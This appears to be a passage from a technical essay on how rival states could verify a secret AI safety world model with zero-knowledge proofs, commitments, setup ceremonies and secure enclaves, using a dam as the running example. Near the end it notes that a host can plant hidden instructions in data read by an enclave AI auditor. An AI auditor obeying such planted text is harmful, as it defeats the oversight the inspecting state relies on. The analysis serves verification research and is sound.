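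A rare error can still undo a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a guarantee over $n$ steps holds in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With an error rate of 0.1% a day, that lower bound is $0.999^{365}$, or 69%, for a year's guarantee. Raising it to 99% requires a model that is wrong on only about one day in a century, as the last row of the table shows. The bound is pessimistic, because most errors in a river model don't cause a flood, but the inspector can't see the model and so can't tell which errors are harmless.

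Average scores hide rare errors even when the test data contains them. If a model gives a storm a probability of one in a billion and the storm occurs, the loss on that day is $-\ln 10^{-9} \approx 20.7$. This raises the average over 10,000 test days by only 0.002. *zkLLMPoT* cites a language model whose average loss on biomedical text fell from 1.32 to 0.99 after extra training. An inspector who accepts scores that vary by that much would miss the error about the storm. For safety, the inspector should therefore check whether the model allowed every recorded day, not how well it did on average.

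Randomly chosen test days may also miss the conditions that the new policy would create. Past records show how the river and the dam behaved under human operators, but a new policy may do things that no operator did. Suppose the real gates jam when they are opened and shut several times a day, and the model leaves this out. The records contain few such days. An AI system searching for a policy that scores well in the model might find one that works the gates this way every day, because doing so has no downside in the model. The inspector could reduce this problem by choosing test days when the operators acted much as the new policy would, if it can find any.

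The worst errors are about situations that never occur in the test data, because no number of checks will catch them. A host could commit to a model that predicts well in peacetime but is far too optimistic about war. Even if the inspector included a war among the test inputs, there would be no true outcome to compare with the model's prediction. Dalrymple and colleagues note that powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations, so the problem extends beyond war.

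### Forecasts scored after the commitment

The inspector can test the model on future days instead of old records. The host commits to its model today, and the inspector scores it on next year's weather, which nobody can know in advance. This prevents the host from already knowing the test data, but it takes a long time. At one check a day, 3,000 checks take about eight years, and developers replace AI systems much sooner. Measuring twenty rivers gives twenty checks a day, but the same storm can hit all of them, so the checks aren't independent. Whenever the host improves its model, it has to make a new commitment and start a new record.

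Economists have studied whether a record of forecasts can expose a forecaster who knows nothing. One popular test, calibration, requires rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, and likewise for every other number. Someone who forecasts 30% every day passes in a place where it rains on 30% of days. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) explains that a clever forecaster can pass without any knowledge of the weather, whatever the weather does. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, show that many other tests have the same weakness. Some tests avoid this weakness, but they have to use what the forecaster would predict after events that have not yet happened.

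A host who commits to a whole world model also fixes those predictions, which makes the host easier to test than one who issues a new forecast every day. But unless the tester assumes something about how the data are generated, an ignorant forecaster can still pass any test that ends in finite time and rarely rejects a true model.

The inspector can do better if it has a model of its own. Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove in *Comparative testing of experts* that a simple test can identify which of two experts is informed, within a fixed time and without assumptions about the true probabilities. The inspector can compare its model with the host's by keeping a running ratio that starts at 1. Each day, it multiplies the ratio by the probability that its own model gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the host's model gave. If the host's model is true, the ratio averages at most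 1 at any later date. As with the gambler who starts with a penny, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so an inspector that rejects the host's model at 20 has at most that chance of rejecting a true model. If the inspector's model is the true one and the two keep making clearly different predictions, the ratio grows without limit.

The host could prove the ratio without revealing its probabilities. But if the two models differ only about war, the ratio stays at 1 while there is peace. *Manipulability of comparative tests* adds that when none of the experts knows the true probabilities, they can all produce forecasts likely to pass. This could easily happen with two governments that are both guessing about the effects of a new technology.

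### Evidence from the host's own planning

A state presumably doesn't plan with a model it knows to be false, so the host could prove that its own decisions agree with the committed model. For example, it could prove that its plan for this month's releases is the best one under that model. The air traffic work described earlier shows how to prove that a hidden plan is optimal, but no published system applies this to world models.

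Such a proof can't show how the host arrived at its plan. A host with two models could make its decisions with the real one and use the invented one only for the proofs, which has no drawback as long as both models lead to the same decisions. The evidence comes from decisions on which the models differ. A host that expects storms of 25 units and wants to avoid floods keeps the reservoir at 75 or lower in spring. Under the invented model, that wastes water that could have generated power, so the host can't prove the cautious plan optimal. It has to either keep the reservoir fuller than its own hydrologists advise or fail the test.

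A cheating host may not mind a flood from this dam, because it would hit the inspector's towns. The test would be much stronger at a dam above the host's own capital. An inspector should therefore ask about decisions where a false model would hurt the host. For military questions, the inspector may not be able to observe any such decisions, since states keep their war plans secret and rarely carry them out.

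### The inspector's own model

If the policy is public, the inspector can also build its own model and check the policy against it. This needs no cryptography or trust in the host, and it works even if the host's model is made up.

But the inspector knows less than the host, so its model has to allow more. Suppose its hydrologists can only rule out inflows above 25 units. The policy then fails the inspector's check even if the true maximum is 6. The failure is still useful because it shows that the two sides need to settle whether more than 20 units can ever flow in on one day. The host could publish "never more than 20" as an assumption, and the inspector could concentrate its measurements on that. For the dam, this makes the secret model almost unnecessary, since anyone can verify that the policy is safe under the published assumption. But a larger system might depend on thousands of such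 facts, many of them secret, so a short public list wouldn't be enough.

A host that wants to hide the policy could prove in zero knowledge that the policy is safe in a model that the inspector publishes. The two sides can also combine their models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest testing a learned world model by checking whether it gives enough weight to particular models written by people, such as those in the scientific literature. Similarly, the host could prove that its committed model allows everything the inspector's published model allows. Any policy that is safe in the host's model is then safe in the inspector's too, and the host's secret knowledge can only add dangers to the check. This protects the inspector against an overly optimistic model, but the host can no longer use its secret knowledge to rule out dangers that the inspector fears, which may have been why it used a detailed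 secret model.

### From the certified policy to the running one

Even if the model is true, the host could certify a careful policy and run a different one. The standard protection is for the host to commit to the policy at certification and later prove that the committed policy produced each action. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* uses this method for the insurer, whose customers receive a proof with every decision. The auditor can sign the commitment so that customers know which model passed.

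South and colleagues propose to "predict, then prove", so that the system can act without waiting for the proof. To reduce the proving work, the inspector can demand proofs for only a random sample of actions. If it challenges 10% of days, a host that runs a different policy on 30 days of the year has about a 4% chance of going undetected, but a host that does so on a single day has a 90% chance, and one day is enough to flood a valley. The dam needs only one decision a day, so the host can prove them all. If the policy and the sensor readings are both public, the inspector can run the policy and check that its outputs match the host's actions.

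None of this shows that the policy received true readings. If the water stands at 85 and the host feeds in a reading of 60, the certified policy correctly keeps the gates shut, and the proof is still valid. The host's staff could also move the gates by hand. The inspector can catch some of this at the dam, because a release of 20 units soon reaches the inspector's own gauges downstream. The inspector has no such outside view of an AI system that works inside the host's computer networks. The host could also run a second, uncertified system elsewhere, and a proof about the first one would still be valid.

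## What a valid proof still reveals

Even if the hidden model is true, the certified policy is the one in use, and its readings are genuine, the inspector may still learn things that the host wanted to hide. A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that the statement is true, but that fact can itself be informative. In the dam example, the claim that the water never rises above 100 implies that the inflow never exceeds 20 units a day. Better cryptography can't hide this, because it follows from the claim being proved.

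Information can leak through the specification's wording, a public certificate, the host's answers over time, and the size and timing of the proofs.

### The specification's vocabulary

Anyone who reads the specification learns that the world model represents the things named in it. The term "water level" reveals nothing secret, since everyone knows that a reservoir has one. But a clause that forbids the AI system to delay messages to a backup command post reveals that the post exists and that the system handles its messages. Sometimes a thing's existence is itself the secret, as when American agencies respond to a request for records by neither confirming nor denying that they have any.

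The host could add decoys, terms that its model doesn't use. In the linear scheme of Berrang and colleagues, this takes little extra work because the secret rules can leave out a decoy variable. In the scheme that lists every state, each yes-or-no decoy doubles the number of states. Six decoys turn a 64-state model into one with 4,096 states, about the most the prototype can handle. Decoys also burden the inspector, who has to negotiate over terms without knowing which matter.

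Alternatively, the states could limit the specification to things the inspector can observe anyway, such as the water level at its own gauges. This protects the host well, but the inspector gets no assurance about dangers it can't already name.

### Public certificates

Two certificates can prove the same specification and reveal different amounts. In the four-state reservoir, the host used the invariant {0, 1, 2} and had to prove that the transitions (0,3), (1,3) and (2,3) are absent. The host could instead publish a ranking function with the values 2, 1 and 0 for the states 0, 1 and 2, and infinity for the flood. Since a step may never lead to a higher rank, the host would also have to prove that (1,0), (2,0) and (2,1) are absent. The inspector would then learn that the water never falls from state 1 or 2 in this model, and $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sets of transitions would fit what it knows,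 compared with 8,192 under the invariant. A program that searches for certificates won't favor the less revealing one unless someone designs it to.

For the dam, a looser range reveals less. All the ranges in this table are valid certificates for the host's model, in which the daily inflow is at most 6 units.

| Published range | What the inspector learns about the greatest inflow |
|---|---|
| 85 or lower | at most 6 |
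| 90 or lower | at most 11 |
| 95 or lower | at most 16 |
| 100 or lower | at most 20 |

The last range reveals no more than the safety claim itself, so the host should publish that one. Such a range doesn't always exist. If the gates took a day to open, a level of 100 would be acceptable today but could lead to a flood tomorrow. The range would then have to stop at a point below 100 that depends on the secret inflow.

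More complicated certificates contain more detail. The ranking function for the connection protocol gives an infinite rank to any fourth waiting period, so a reader learns that the computer makes at most three attempts. The reader can also work out the longest possible wait from the number 256 in the function's formula.

The linear scheme has the same weakness. In the example with one secret rule, the public claim was that from a level of 7 or lower, the next level never reaches 10. The host hides both the rule and the multipliers, but the proof rules out a rise of 3 from 7 to 10, so the inspector learns that the secret limit on the rise is at most 2. If the host has also proved that its model allows every recorded day, and the level rose by 2 on one of those days, the inspector can conclude that the limit is exactly 2 and so knows the whole rule.

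Berrang and colleagues warn that, although their commitment and proof reveal nothing about the system, the public specification or certificate might fit only one system. Anyone could then reconstruct the secret. They leave it to users to choose a specification and certificate that don't reveal too much, and describe a systematic way of choosing them as an open problem.

The obvious defence, which nobody has built for either scheme, is to move the certificate into the witness, as in the target relation. This would be a lot of work for the host. In the listing scheme, the two sides could no longer draw up a list of forbidden transitions, so the host would have to prove something about every pair of states. In the linear scheme, half of the matrix products multiply a secret by something public. These would become products of two secrets, which are harder to prove. The host would also have to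 prove that the regions of the ranking function cover every state and that no rank is negative, which the inspector can currently check with an ordinary solver.

The inspector would also learn less from a hidden certificate, which shows only that the water never exceeds the limit. The range "85 or lower" shows that it stays at least 15 units below the limit.

### Repeated questions

Even when a single proof with a hidden certificate reveals little, a series of them can reveal a lot. Suppose the inspector knows from the first proof that the greatest inflow is between 0 and 20. It then asks whether the policy would still be safe if the gates opened at a higher level $T$ instead of 80. The worst day starts at level $T - 1$ with the gates shut, so the policy is safe only if the greatest inflow is at most $101 - T$.

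| Gates open at | Safe if the greatest inflow is at most | Host's answer | Values still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 10 | proof | 0 to 10 |
| 96 | 5 | no proof | 6 to 10 |
| 93 | 8 | proof | 6 to 8 |
| 94 | 7 | proof | 6 or 7 |
| 95 | 6 | proof | 6 |

The inspector has learned the secret figure from five reasonable-looking questions. The host could claim that it merely failed to find a certificate in the second case. That does happen with complicated systems, but the inspector wouldn't believe it for a model this simple.

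Each yes-or-no answer can halve the possibilities, so 20 answers can pick out one value among $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. That is enough to find which square contains a hidden fuel depot on a map of 1,024 by 1,024 squares.

Information theorists measure such leaks in bits, where one bit halves the possibilities. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) proposes zero-knowledge proofs for supervising American banks and counts at most one bit for each pass-or-fail result. Ten checks a quarter then reveal at most 40 bits a year. This limit holds on average, but a single surprising answer can reveal more. If the inspector was 99% sure that a policy would pass, a pass reveals about 0.01 bits and a failure about 6.6 bits. A host that always succeeds in proving the same specification after each software update therefore reveals very little, and the danger comes from questions whose answers the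 inspector can't predict.

Publishing a number usually reveals more than publishing only whether the test was passed. Suppose that, in the comparative test of forecasts, the host published the running ratio every day, and one day it rose from 1 to 1.5. If the inspector's model gave that day's weather a probability of 0.3, the inspector could work out that the host's model gave it 0.2. The host should therefore prove only that the ratio is still below 20. Uddin and colleagues suggest adding random noise if a supervisor needs to see the actual numbers. Noise protects the host, but it leaves the inspector less sure when a result is close to the limit.

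An inspector also needs good questions, which can be hard to find. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) studies how much a fairness audit reveals about which model is being tested. In one example, the answers provided about 5.64 bits, which cuts the number of candidate models by a factor of 50. The paper also proves that finding a small set of questions that would identify any model is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. This is weak protection for a host because some cases are easy, such as the search for the dam's inflow, which needed only subtraction.

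### Refusals

A refusal can reveal as much as an answer, even if the host refuses only questions whose answers would reveal too much. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives an example from database research. A database holds three secret numbers and rejects any query whose answer would reveal one of them. A user asks for their sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest number and is refused. If the largest were 7, the user still wouldn't know which number it was or what the others were, so the database would have answered. Only an answer of 5 would reveal any of the numbers, because three numbers that add up to 15 and don't exceed 5 must all be 5. The user can therefore work out all three numbers from the refusal.

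The remedy is for the guardian to decide whether to refuse without looking at the secret. It considers only the questions and the earlier answers, and refuses if any set of numbers consistent with them would make the new answer dangerous. After giving the sum, it would always refuse to name the largest number, even if the numbers were 2, 6 and 7 and the answer was harmless. Anyone who knows the questions and the earlier answers could predict this refusal, so it reveals nothing.

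A host can use this rule to decide which questions to accept, but not which of the accepted ones to answer with a proof. It can't prove a false claim, so its silence on an accepted question suggests the claim is false. Each accepted question can therefore reveal something about the model.

### Limits on questions

The two states could limit what the host reveals by writing all the questions into the treaty. In the search for the inflow, each question depended on the answer to the last, so 20 questions could single out one number among a million. If the states fix 20 thresholds in advance, the answers can only place a hidden number in one of 21 intervals. The host can also work out before signing what each possible set of answers would reveal. However, the inspector can't follow up a suspicion or ask about a danger discovered after the treaty comes into force.

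Coarse thresholds protect the host further, but they restrict what it can do. Suppose the treaty allows questions only about gates that open at 80, 90 or 100. The host can prove that 90 is safe but not that 100 is, so the inspector learns that the greatest inflow is between 2 and 11. The host then has to open the gates at 90 even though 95 would be safe, so it gives up five units of storage. The inspector can't tell whether a policy that passes has a comfortable safety margin or none.

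Even when the number of questions is limited, the inspector can choose which ones to ask. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) limits the questions in a system where an AI auditor, running inside protected hardware, reads private data and answers a rival's questions. The auditor can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each reply carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits. Rowstron points out that this is far too little to reconstruct a 256-bit key or a model's weights. But military secrets can be much shorter, and 80 bits would be enough to locate four fuel depots on a map.

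Rowstron's limit also applies to a single session. In a treaty between states, it would have to cover the treaty's whole life, because an inspector remembers earlier answers, and all countries that might share what they learn. If the limit is tight and every software update uses up a question, the inspector may have none left when a suspicious update arrives. A host could cause this by updating its policy often.

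### Size and timing

A proof's length can reveal how complicated the hidden data is. This happens with the linear scheme but not with the listing scheme, whose proofs all have the same length. For the connection protocol, the linear scheme produces 217 conditions if the computer makes at most two attempts, 260 for three and 303 for four. An inspector who counts the conditions could work out the maximum number of attempts even if the certificate were hidden.

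The host can hide the number of rules by padding, for example by adding copies of existing rules, which don't change the model. If the host always rounds the number up to the next power of two, the inspector learns only a range, such as 33 to 64. This at most roughly doubles the number of conditions, but both sides have more work because the inspector has to check the padding too.

*Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (Karthikeyan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds on zkUNSAT and handles formulas with "for every" and "there exists", which can express that a plan works whatever its environment does. Its protocol hides the refutation but reveals upper limits on the number of steps and on the number of claims in a statement. To hide the size of each statement, zkUNSAT pads them all to the size of the largest, although most are much smaller. When Karthikeyan and colleagues sorted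 the statements into groups of similar size, the running time fell by about half, but the groups reveal part of the refutation's structure. Nobody knows how much the upper limits would help a rival find the refutation. The host could avoid the question by always padding to the largest size that the public formula allows, but for some formulas that size is far too large to be practical.

The time a host takes to answer can also depend on the secret. *Remote Side-Channel Attacks on Anonymous Transactions* (Tramèr, Boneh and Paterson, 2020) reports such a leak in Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide payments. The time its software needed to produce a proof depended on the payment amount, which the proof itself hid. Stanford University's summary of the paper describes the correlation as strong but says that it may be hard to measure from a distance. Measuring it could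 be easier under a treaty, because the inspector knows when it asked a question and when the answer came. Berrang and colleagues note that the time needed to find a certificate may also depend on the secret system.

A fixed delay removes this clue. Rowstron suggests a constant response time, for example 20 minutes, but did not implement it. Two governments might agree on 30 days, if that is long enough for the hardest proof. The inspector would then wait 30 days even for an easy proof. During that time, the host would have to leave an improved policy unused, or the inspector would have to accept that it runs without a proof.

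A spy who can run a program on the host's processor can learn more than the total running time. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. By timing its own access to the cache, the spy's program can tell which data the host's program has just used. Mukherjee, Rechberger and Schofnegger (2024), in *Cache Timing Leakages in Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, found that several common software libraries for zero-knowledge proofs leak information this way, and that the leak can expose parts of the witness. They rewrote some of the libraries so that the running time no longer depends on the secret, and the slowdown was relatively small. This protection adds no work for the inspector, since the proofs stay the same.

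## What each side must trust: setup, cryptography and hardware

Rewritten libraries protect the host from a spy on its own processor, but both states also depend on things that neither can fix by rewriting a program. Many proof systems need parameters that somebody must generate in advance, and all practical ones rely on mathematical problems that are assumed to be too hard for anyone to solve.

### The secret number behind KZG

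Berrang and colleagues' first scheme, which lists the forbidden transitions, uses KZG commitments. The public parameters for these commitments are the encoded powers of a secret number $\tau$. Nobody needs $\tau$ after the setup, but anyone who keeps it can forge proofs.

In the four-state reservoir, the inspector checks that the host's polynomials satisfy $p(\tau) = h(\tau)\,Z(\tau)$, where $Z(X) = (X-3)(X-7)(X-11)$. If the real system contains a forbidden transition, no polynomial $h$ fits. But the inspector sees only one encoded value of $h$, and a cheat who knows $\tau$ can work out what that value should be. In a field with 101 elements and with $\tau = 20$,

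$$Z(20) = 17 \times 13 \times 9 = 1989,$$

which is 70 in this field. If $p(20)$ is 35, the cheat needs a number $y$ with $70y = 35$. The number 51 works, since $70 \times 51 = 3570$, which is 35 in this field. The cheat encodes 51, sends it as $h(\tau)$ and passes.

Without $\tau$, the cheat would have to divide an encoded number by $\tau - 3$, $\tau - 7$ and $\tau - 11$. Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg's *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications* bases the scheme's security on the assumption that nobody can do this kind of division. They note that a closely related assumption becomes more demanding as the list of published powers grows. For 4,000 states, that list has about 16 million entries.

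A host that knows $\tau$ can also change its world model after committing to it, because a KZG commitment fixes only the polynomial's value at $\tau$. If $\tau = 20$, for example, the polynomial $X$ and the constant 20 both equal 20 at $\tau$, so they have the same commitment. The second scheme of Berrang and colleagues, for linear rules, uses two secret numbers in its setup, and somebody has to destroy both.

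### Harm to the inspector and harm to the host

A leftover secret harms the inspector, but it doesn't expose the host's model if the host masks its commitment properly. A masked commitment to a number $v$ encodes

$$v + x r,$$

where $r$ is the host's random number and $x$ is a fixed number that nobody should know. Masked KZG commitments have the same form, with the value of a random polynomial in place of $r$. Even an inspector who knew every secret of the setup couldn't tell $v$ from such a commitment, because $r$ could be anything. That inspector could also make up an acceptable proof from the commitment alone, so the host's real proof would add nothing to what it knows.

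*Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) makes the same distinction for Groth16, a widely used system with very short proofs. If everyone who took part in the setup colludes, they can forge proofs but can't uncover the hidden data. The danger to the host is malformed parameters, which can produce proofs that are sound but leak information.

For example, if the setup secretly uses $x = 0$, the random number has no effect, and an inspector can find the dam's greatest inflow by encoding every value from 0 to 20.

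The host can protect itself by checking the parameters. It would recognise an encoded zero at once, and it can find subtler faults by using the one multiplication that the encoding allows to test whether each published power equals the previous one times $\tau$. The inspector cannot check that $\tau$ was deleted, because nobody can prove that they no longer have a number. If a single state had to generate the parameters, it should therefore be the inspector. But an inspector who kept $\tau$ could forge proofs about the host's committed model and show them to other governments.

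Better design can't entirely remove the inspector's need to trust the setup. A proof is zero-knowledge if someone without the host's secret could have produced it, and in systems of this kind, anyone who knows the setup's secret could do so. A cheating host who knew the setup's secret could prove a false statement in the same way. *NIZKs with Maliciously Chosen CRS* (2024) studies how much secrecy and soundness survive when the authority that runs the setup is corrupt.

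### A ceremony for two rivals

The two states can generate the parameters together so that neither ever knows $\tau$. *Lite-PoT* (2025) describes the property that makes this possible. Anyone can take a list of encoded powers and multiply a new secret number into it, without knowing the old one. With two states, the ceremony could run as follows:

1. The host picks a secret number $a$ and publishes the encoded powers of $a$.
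2. The inspector checks that the list is well formed and that $a$ isn't 0.
3. The inspector picks a secret number $b$ and multiplies the first entry by $b$, the second by $b^2$, the third by $b^3$ and so on.
4. The inspector publishes the new list with a proof that it knows the number it multiplied in, and the host checks both.
5. Each state destroys its own number.

If $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, the entries 3, 9 and 27 become 15, 225 and 3,375, the first three powers of 15. The inspector works only with encoded entries, so it doesn't learn that $a = 3$. The check in step 2 matters because a host that chose 0 would know the product was 0 whatever the inspector chose.

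Forging a proof requires both $a$ and $b$. *Layer 2 Coordinated Trusted Setup for Continuous CRS Generation* (2026) gives the general rule that such a setup is secure if at least one participant is honest and discards its number. A user of a blockchain ceremony has to hope that such a participant exists, but an inspector can be that participant. The inspector should assume that the host has kept $a$, and it has a strong incentive to destroy $b$.

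The inspector must trust its own computer. If the host's spies copy $b$, every later proof becomes worthless, and the inspector may never find out. The inspector should therefore bring its own machine, keep it offline, and destroy it afterwards. The machine needs this protection only during the ceremony, which can be short. Berrang and colleagues' prototype took three minutes to set up a system with about 3,600 states.

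*Lite-PoT* lists four practical difficulties: the participants must agree on the final list, each must update the list without replacing it, everyone needs access to the list and its history, and nobody may keep a participant out. Most of these are easy for two delegations in one room. Replacement is the serious one, because an inspector that discarded the host's list and started a new one would know $\tau$. The proof in step 4 prevents this. Public ceremonies have their own weaknesses, and Baghery (2025), in *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau*, aims to make current ones more reliable against potential threats.

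The ceremony doesn't assure other countries that the host and the inspector aren't working together. If both kept their numbers, they could multiply them and forge proofs, perhaps to hide from other treaty members that neither is complying. A third state can protect itself by multiplying in its own number. But a state that joins later changes $\tau$, so the host has to commit to its model again and repeat its proofs. The two states could also start from the published result of an existing public ceremony and multiply in their own numbers. Forging a proof would then require the help of everyone who had contributed to that ceremony.

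Groth16 requires a second ceremony for each set of equations. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship* reuses a public ceremony for the first stage and repeats the second only when the equations or the fixed numbers in them change. In a treaty, even a small change to the checker would require the delegations to meet again for a new second ceremony. KZG parameters don't depend on the equations, so the states can keep them until a model needs a longer list of parameters.

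### Proof systems without a secret setup

Other systems avoid the problem because they have no secret to destroy. Bulletproofs use a set of public elements that anyone can derive by hashing an agreed phrase. Hash-based proofs, the best known of which are STARKs, need only a hash function. The host commits to large tables of intermediate values by hashing them, then opens a few entries at random positions.

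The Groth16 and STARK sizes in this table come from a teaching notebook on CoCalc. The Bulletproofs size assumes 32 bytes for each of a proof's 19 elements.

| System | Secret setup | Size of a proof | Soundness relies on | Resists quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KZG, as in the listing scheme | yes | about 100 bytes | hard problems about encoded powers | no |
| Groth16 | yes, for each set of equations | 192 bytes | similar problems | no |
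| Bulletproofs | no | about 600 bytes for one range check | the discrete logarithm problem | no |
| STARKs | no | about 50 to 200 kilobytes | the hash function | yes |

The discrete logarithm problem is to recover a number from its encoded form. A large enough quantum computer could solve it and therefore forge proofs in the first three systems.

Small proofs matter on a blockchain, where thousands of computers store each one, but two governments could easily exchange 200 kilobytes. They therefore have little reason to accept a secret setup to get a smaller proof. Checking time is more of a concern. A Bulletproof is short but can take a long time to check, because the work grows in proportion to the size of the statement.

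Of Berrang and colleagues' two schemes, the listing scheme would be easier to switch to hash-based cryptography. It needs a way to commit to a polynomial and prove that the polynomial is zero at certain points, and hash-based methods exist for that. The linear scheme adds hidden numbers by multiplying their commitments. Hashes can't be combined this way, so a hash-based version would need a new design.

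### Secrecy has to outlast the proof

The inspector needs soundness to hold only when it accepts a proof. If someone finds a way to forge such proofs ten years later, that doesn't invalidate an honest proof made today. However, the host's secret may have to stay hidden for decades, and the inspector can store the commitment and the proof indefinitely.

A masked commitment can protect the secret forever. Suppose we use the field with 101 elements again, $x$ is 10, and the commitment encodes 36.

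| Greatest inflow $v$ | Random number $r$ | $v + 10r$ in this field |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 36 |
| 20 | 42 | 440 = 36 |
| 25 | 92 | 945 = 36 |

A rival with unlimited computing power could recover the 36, but it still couldn't tell whether the inflow is 6, 20 or 25, because every possible value of $v$ has a matching $r$. Cryptographers call such a commitment perfectly hiding.

The drawback, shown in the same table, is that a host that can find $x$ could commit to 25 and later open the commitment as 6. As o1Labs notes, no commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding, so at least one side must rely on a problem being hard to solve. With a perfectly hiding commitment, a mathematical breakthrough would let the host cheat the inspector. If the host encoded $v$ without a mask, no amount of computing power would let it cheat, but a breakthrough would expose its secret. A perfectly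 hiding commitment is therefore the better choice for a secret world model.

Both schemes of Berrang and colleagues use perfectly hiding commitments. The rest of the proof must not leak either, and for parts of the linear scheme, their argument that it doesn't leak assumes the hash function is an ideal source of random numbers. Groth16 also keeps the witness secret unconditionally if the host follows the rules, according to *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship*. A host should avoid the simpler version of KZG without the mask, which Kate and colleagues describe, because its secrecy depends on the discrete logarithm problem. The secrecy of hash-based proofs depends on the hash function. Before using zkUNSAT, ZKSMT or one of the zkML systems, a host would have to examine the commitment and every later message, because a single message with weaker protection could reveal the model in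 the future.

Soundness also has to last as long as the host keeps using the same commitment. The forecast test described earlier needs 3,000 daily checks, which take about eight years. If the host learns in the fifth year how to open its commitment to a different model, it can switch to one that fits the weather so far. The states would have to move to a new system before the old one fails, with a proof that both commitments contain the same model, because that proof would be worthless after a break.

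### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had independently found flaws in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on while testing unreleased AI models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have always been there. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The flaws don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

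Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had confirmed two days earlier that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, wouldn't say which algorithms these are or whether the attack needs a quantum computer.

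The companies haven't named the algorithms either, so the announcements don't reveal whether any particular proof system is affected. The post-quantum standards cover encryption and digital signatures, not zero-knowledge proofs, so they don't offer a replacement for a weak proof system.

Two other results from 2026 are separate from this one. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented one attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a reduced version of the cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. Then, a few days before the joint statement, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on two of the post-quantum standards. According to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, even a computer that could perform $2^{1000}$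 quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack requires. Still, the attack on HAWK shows that a scheme designed to resist quantum computers can be weak for another reason.

For two rival states, the secrecy around the December findings may matter as much as the findings. Whitehouse said the NCSC had heard of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Governments outside that partnership presumably had to wait for the public announcement. If a host knew of a weakness in the agreed proof system and its inspector didn't, the host could forge proofs for years. If the weakness had always existed, the inspector couldn't rely on its older records either, because the host may have known of it when it made its first proof.

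After such a discovery, the inspector could ask the host to repeat its proofs in another system. It could also ask from the start for two proofs based on different mathematics and accept only if both are valid, so that a cheat would have to break both systems. ITPro quotes Vadim Lyubashevsky, a cryptographer at IBM, who similarly recommends evaluating combinations of encryption methods so that security doesn't rest on one kind of mathematics. Two proofs take at least twice as much work as one, and give a rival two chances to uncover the secret unless both are perfectly hiding.

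An inspector could store proofs now in the hope of breaking them later, as adversaries already do with encrypted traffic. In a joint statement, the American agencies said the recent advances posed no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency separately wrote of a significant one. In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, the security researcher Steve Povolny explains the difference by pointing to this practice of recording encrypted traffic.

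A treaty would therefore need rules for replacing its proof system. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advises organisations to keep pace because cryptography is developing faster than they are used to. But a hurried replacement is also risky. Schneier (2025), in *NCSC Guidance on "Advanced Cryptography"*, quotes the agency's warning that users should almost never design or implement their own cryptography, least of all the advanced kinds, which include zero-knowledge proofs. States would almost certainly have to do some of this, because most of the extensions they would need exist only on paper. They can at least write their programs separately, so that the host makes proofs with its own software and the inspector checks them with its own. Both must still examine the equations, because a missing equation could let a false proof pass.

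### An ordinary checker in secure hardware

The states could do without a zero-knowledge proof if a program that both of them trust checked the secret model and revealed only the result. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. The arrangement by Rowstron, in which an enclave contains an AI auditor, suggests how this could work with an ordinary checker:

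1. Both states read the checker's source code and compute a hash of the program.
2. The host starts the program in an enclave, where it generates a fresh signing key.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the program's hash and the new key.
4. The inspector verifies this signature, using the chip manufacturer's public key, and compares the hash with its own.
5. The host loads the secret model and the safety certificate. The program checks them, signs the result together with a commitment to the model, and erases everything else.

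The main advantage of an enclave is speed, because the checker runs as a normal program. A Lean proof that takes one minute to check would take about a month in the zero-knowledge virtual machine described earlier, but should take little more than a minute in an enclave. The states could also use tools that nobody has translated into equations, such as an ordinary probabilistic model checker. An enclave could also handle the model of three road bridges, which is far too large for the listing scheme.

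An enclave can run an AI auditor, which can answer questions that have no formal definition. Rowstron's auditor examined the code behind 21 published computer science papers and judged five properties of each, such as whether the code implements the system that the paper describes. When Rowstron gave it the wrong code as a control, it detected the mismatch. But this approach has two problems that an ordinary checker doesn't. A host can hide instructions to the auditor in its data, and Rowstron concedes that the system can't keep them out, only record that the auditor read them. The prototype also has a mode that sends parts of the private data to an outside AI model for better judgement, which would be unacceptable for a state secret.

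The inspector has to trust the manufacturer's signing key, because anyone who has it can sign a report about a program that never ran. Rowstron's examples of suitable hardware come from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, all American companies. If the United States were the host, a Chinese inspector would have to consider that the American government might have the key. If China were the host, it would have to consider that the chip might contain a hidden way to read out the model. As with information barriers for warheads, neither side can examine the electronics thoroughly enough to rule this out.

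The machine's location raises a similar conflict. A host won't load its secrets into a computer on foreign soil. But if the computer is in the host's own building, the host has unlimited time and the equipment of a state laboratory to try to extract the processor's keys.

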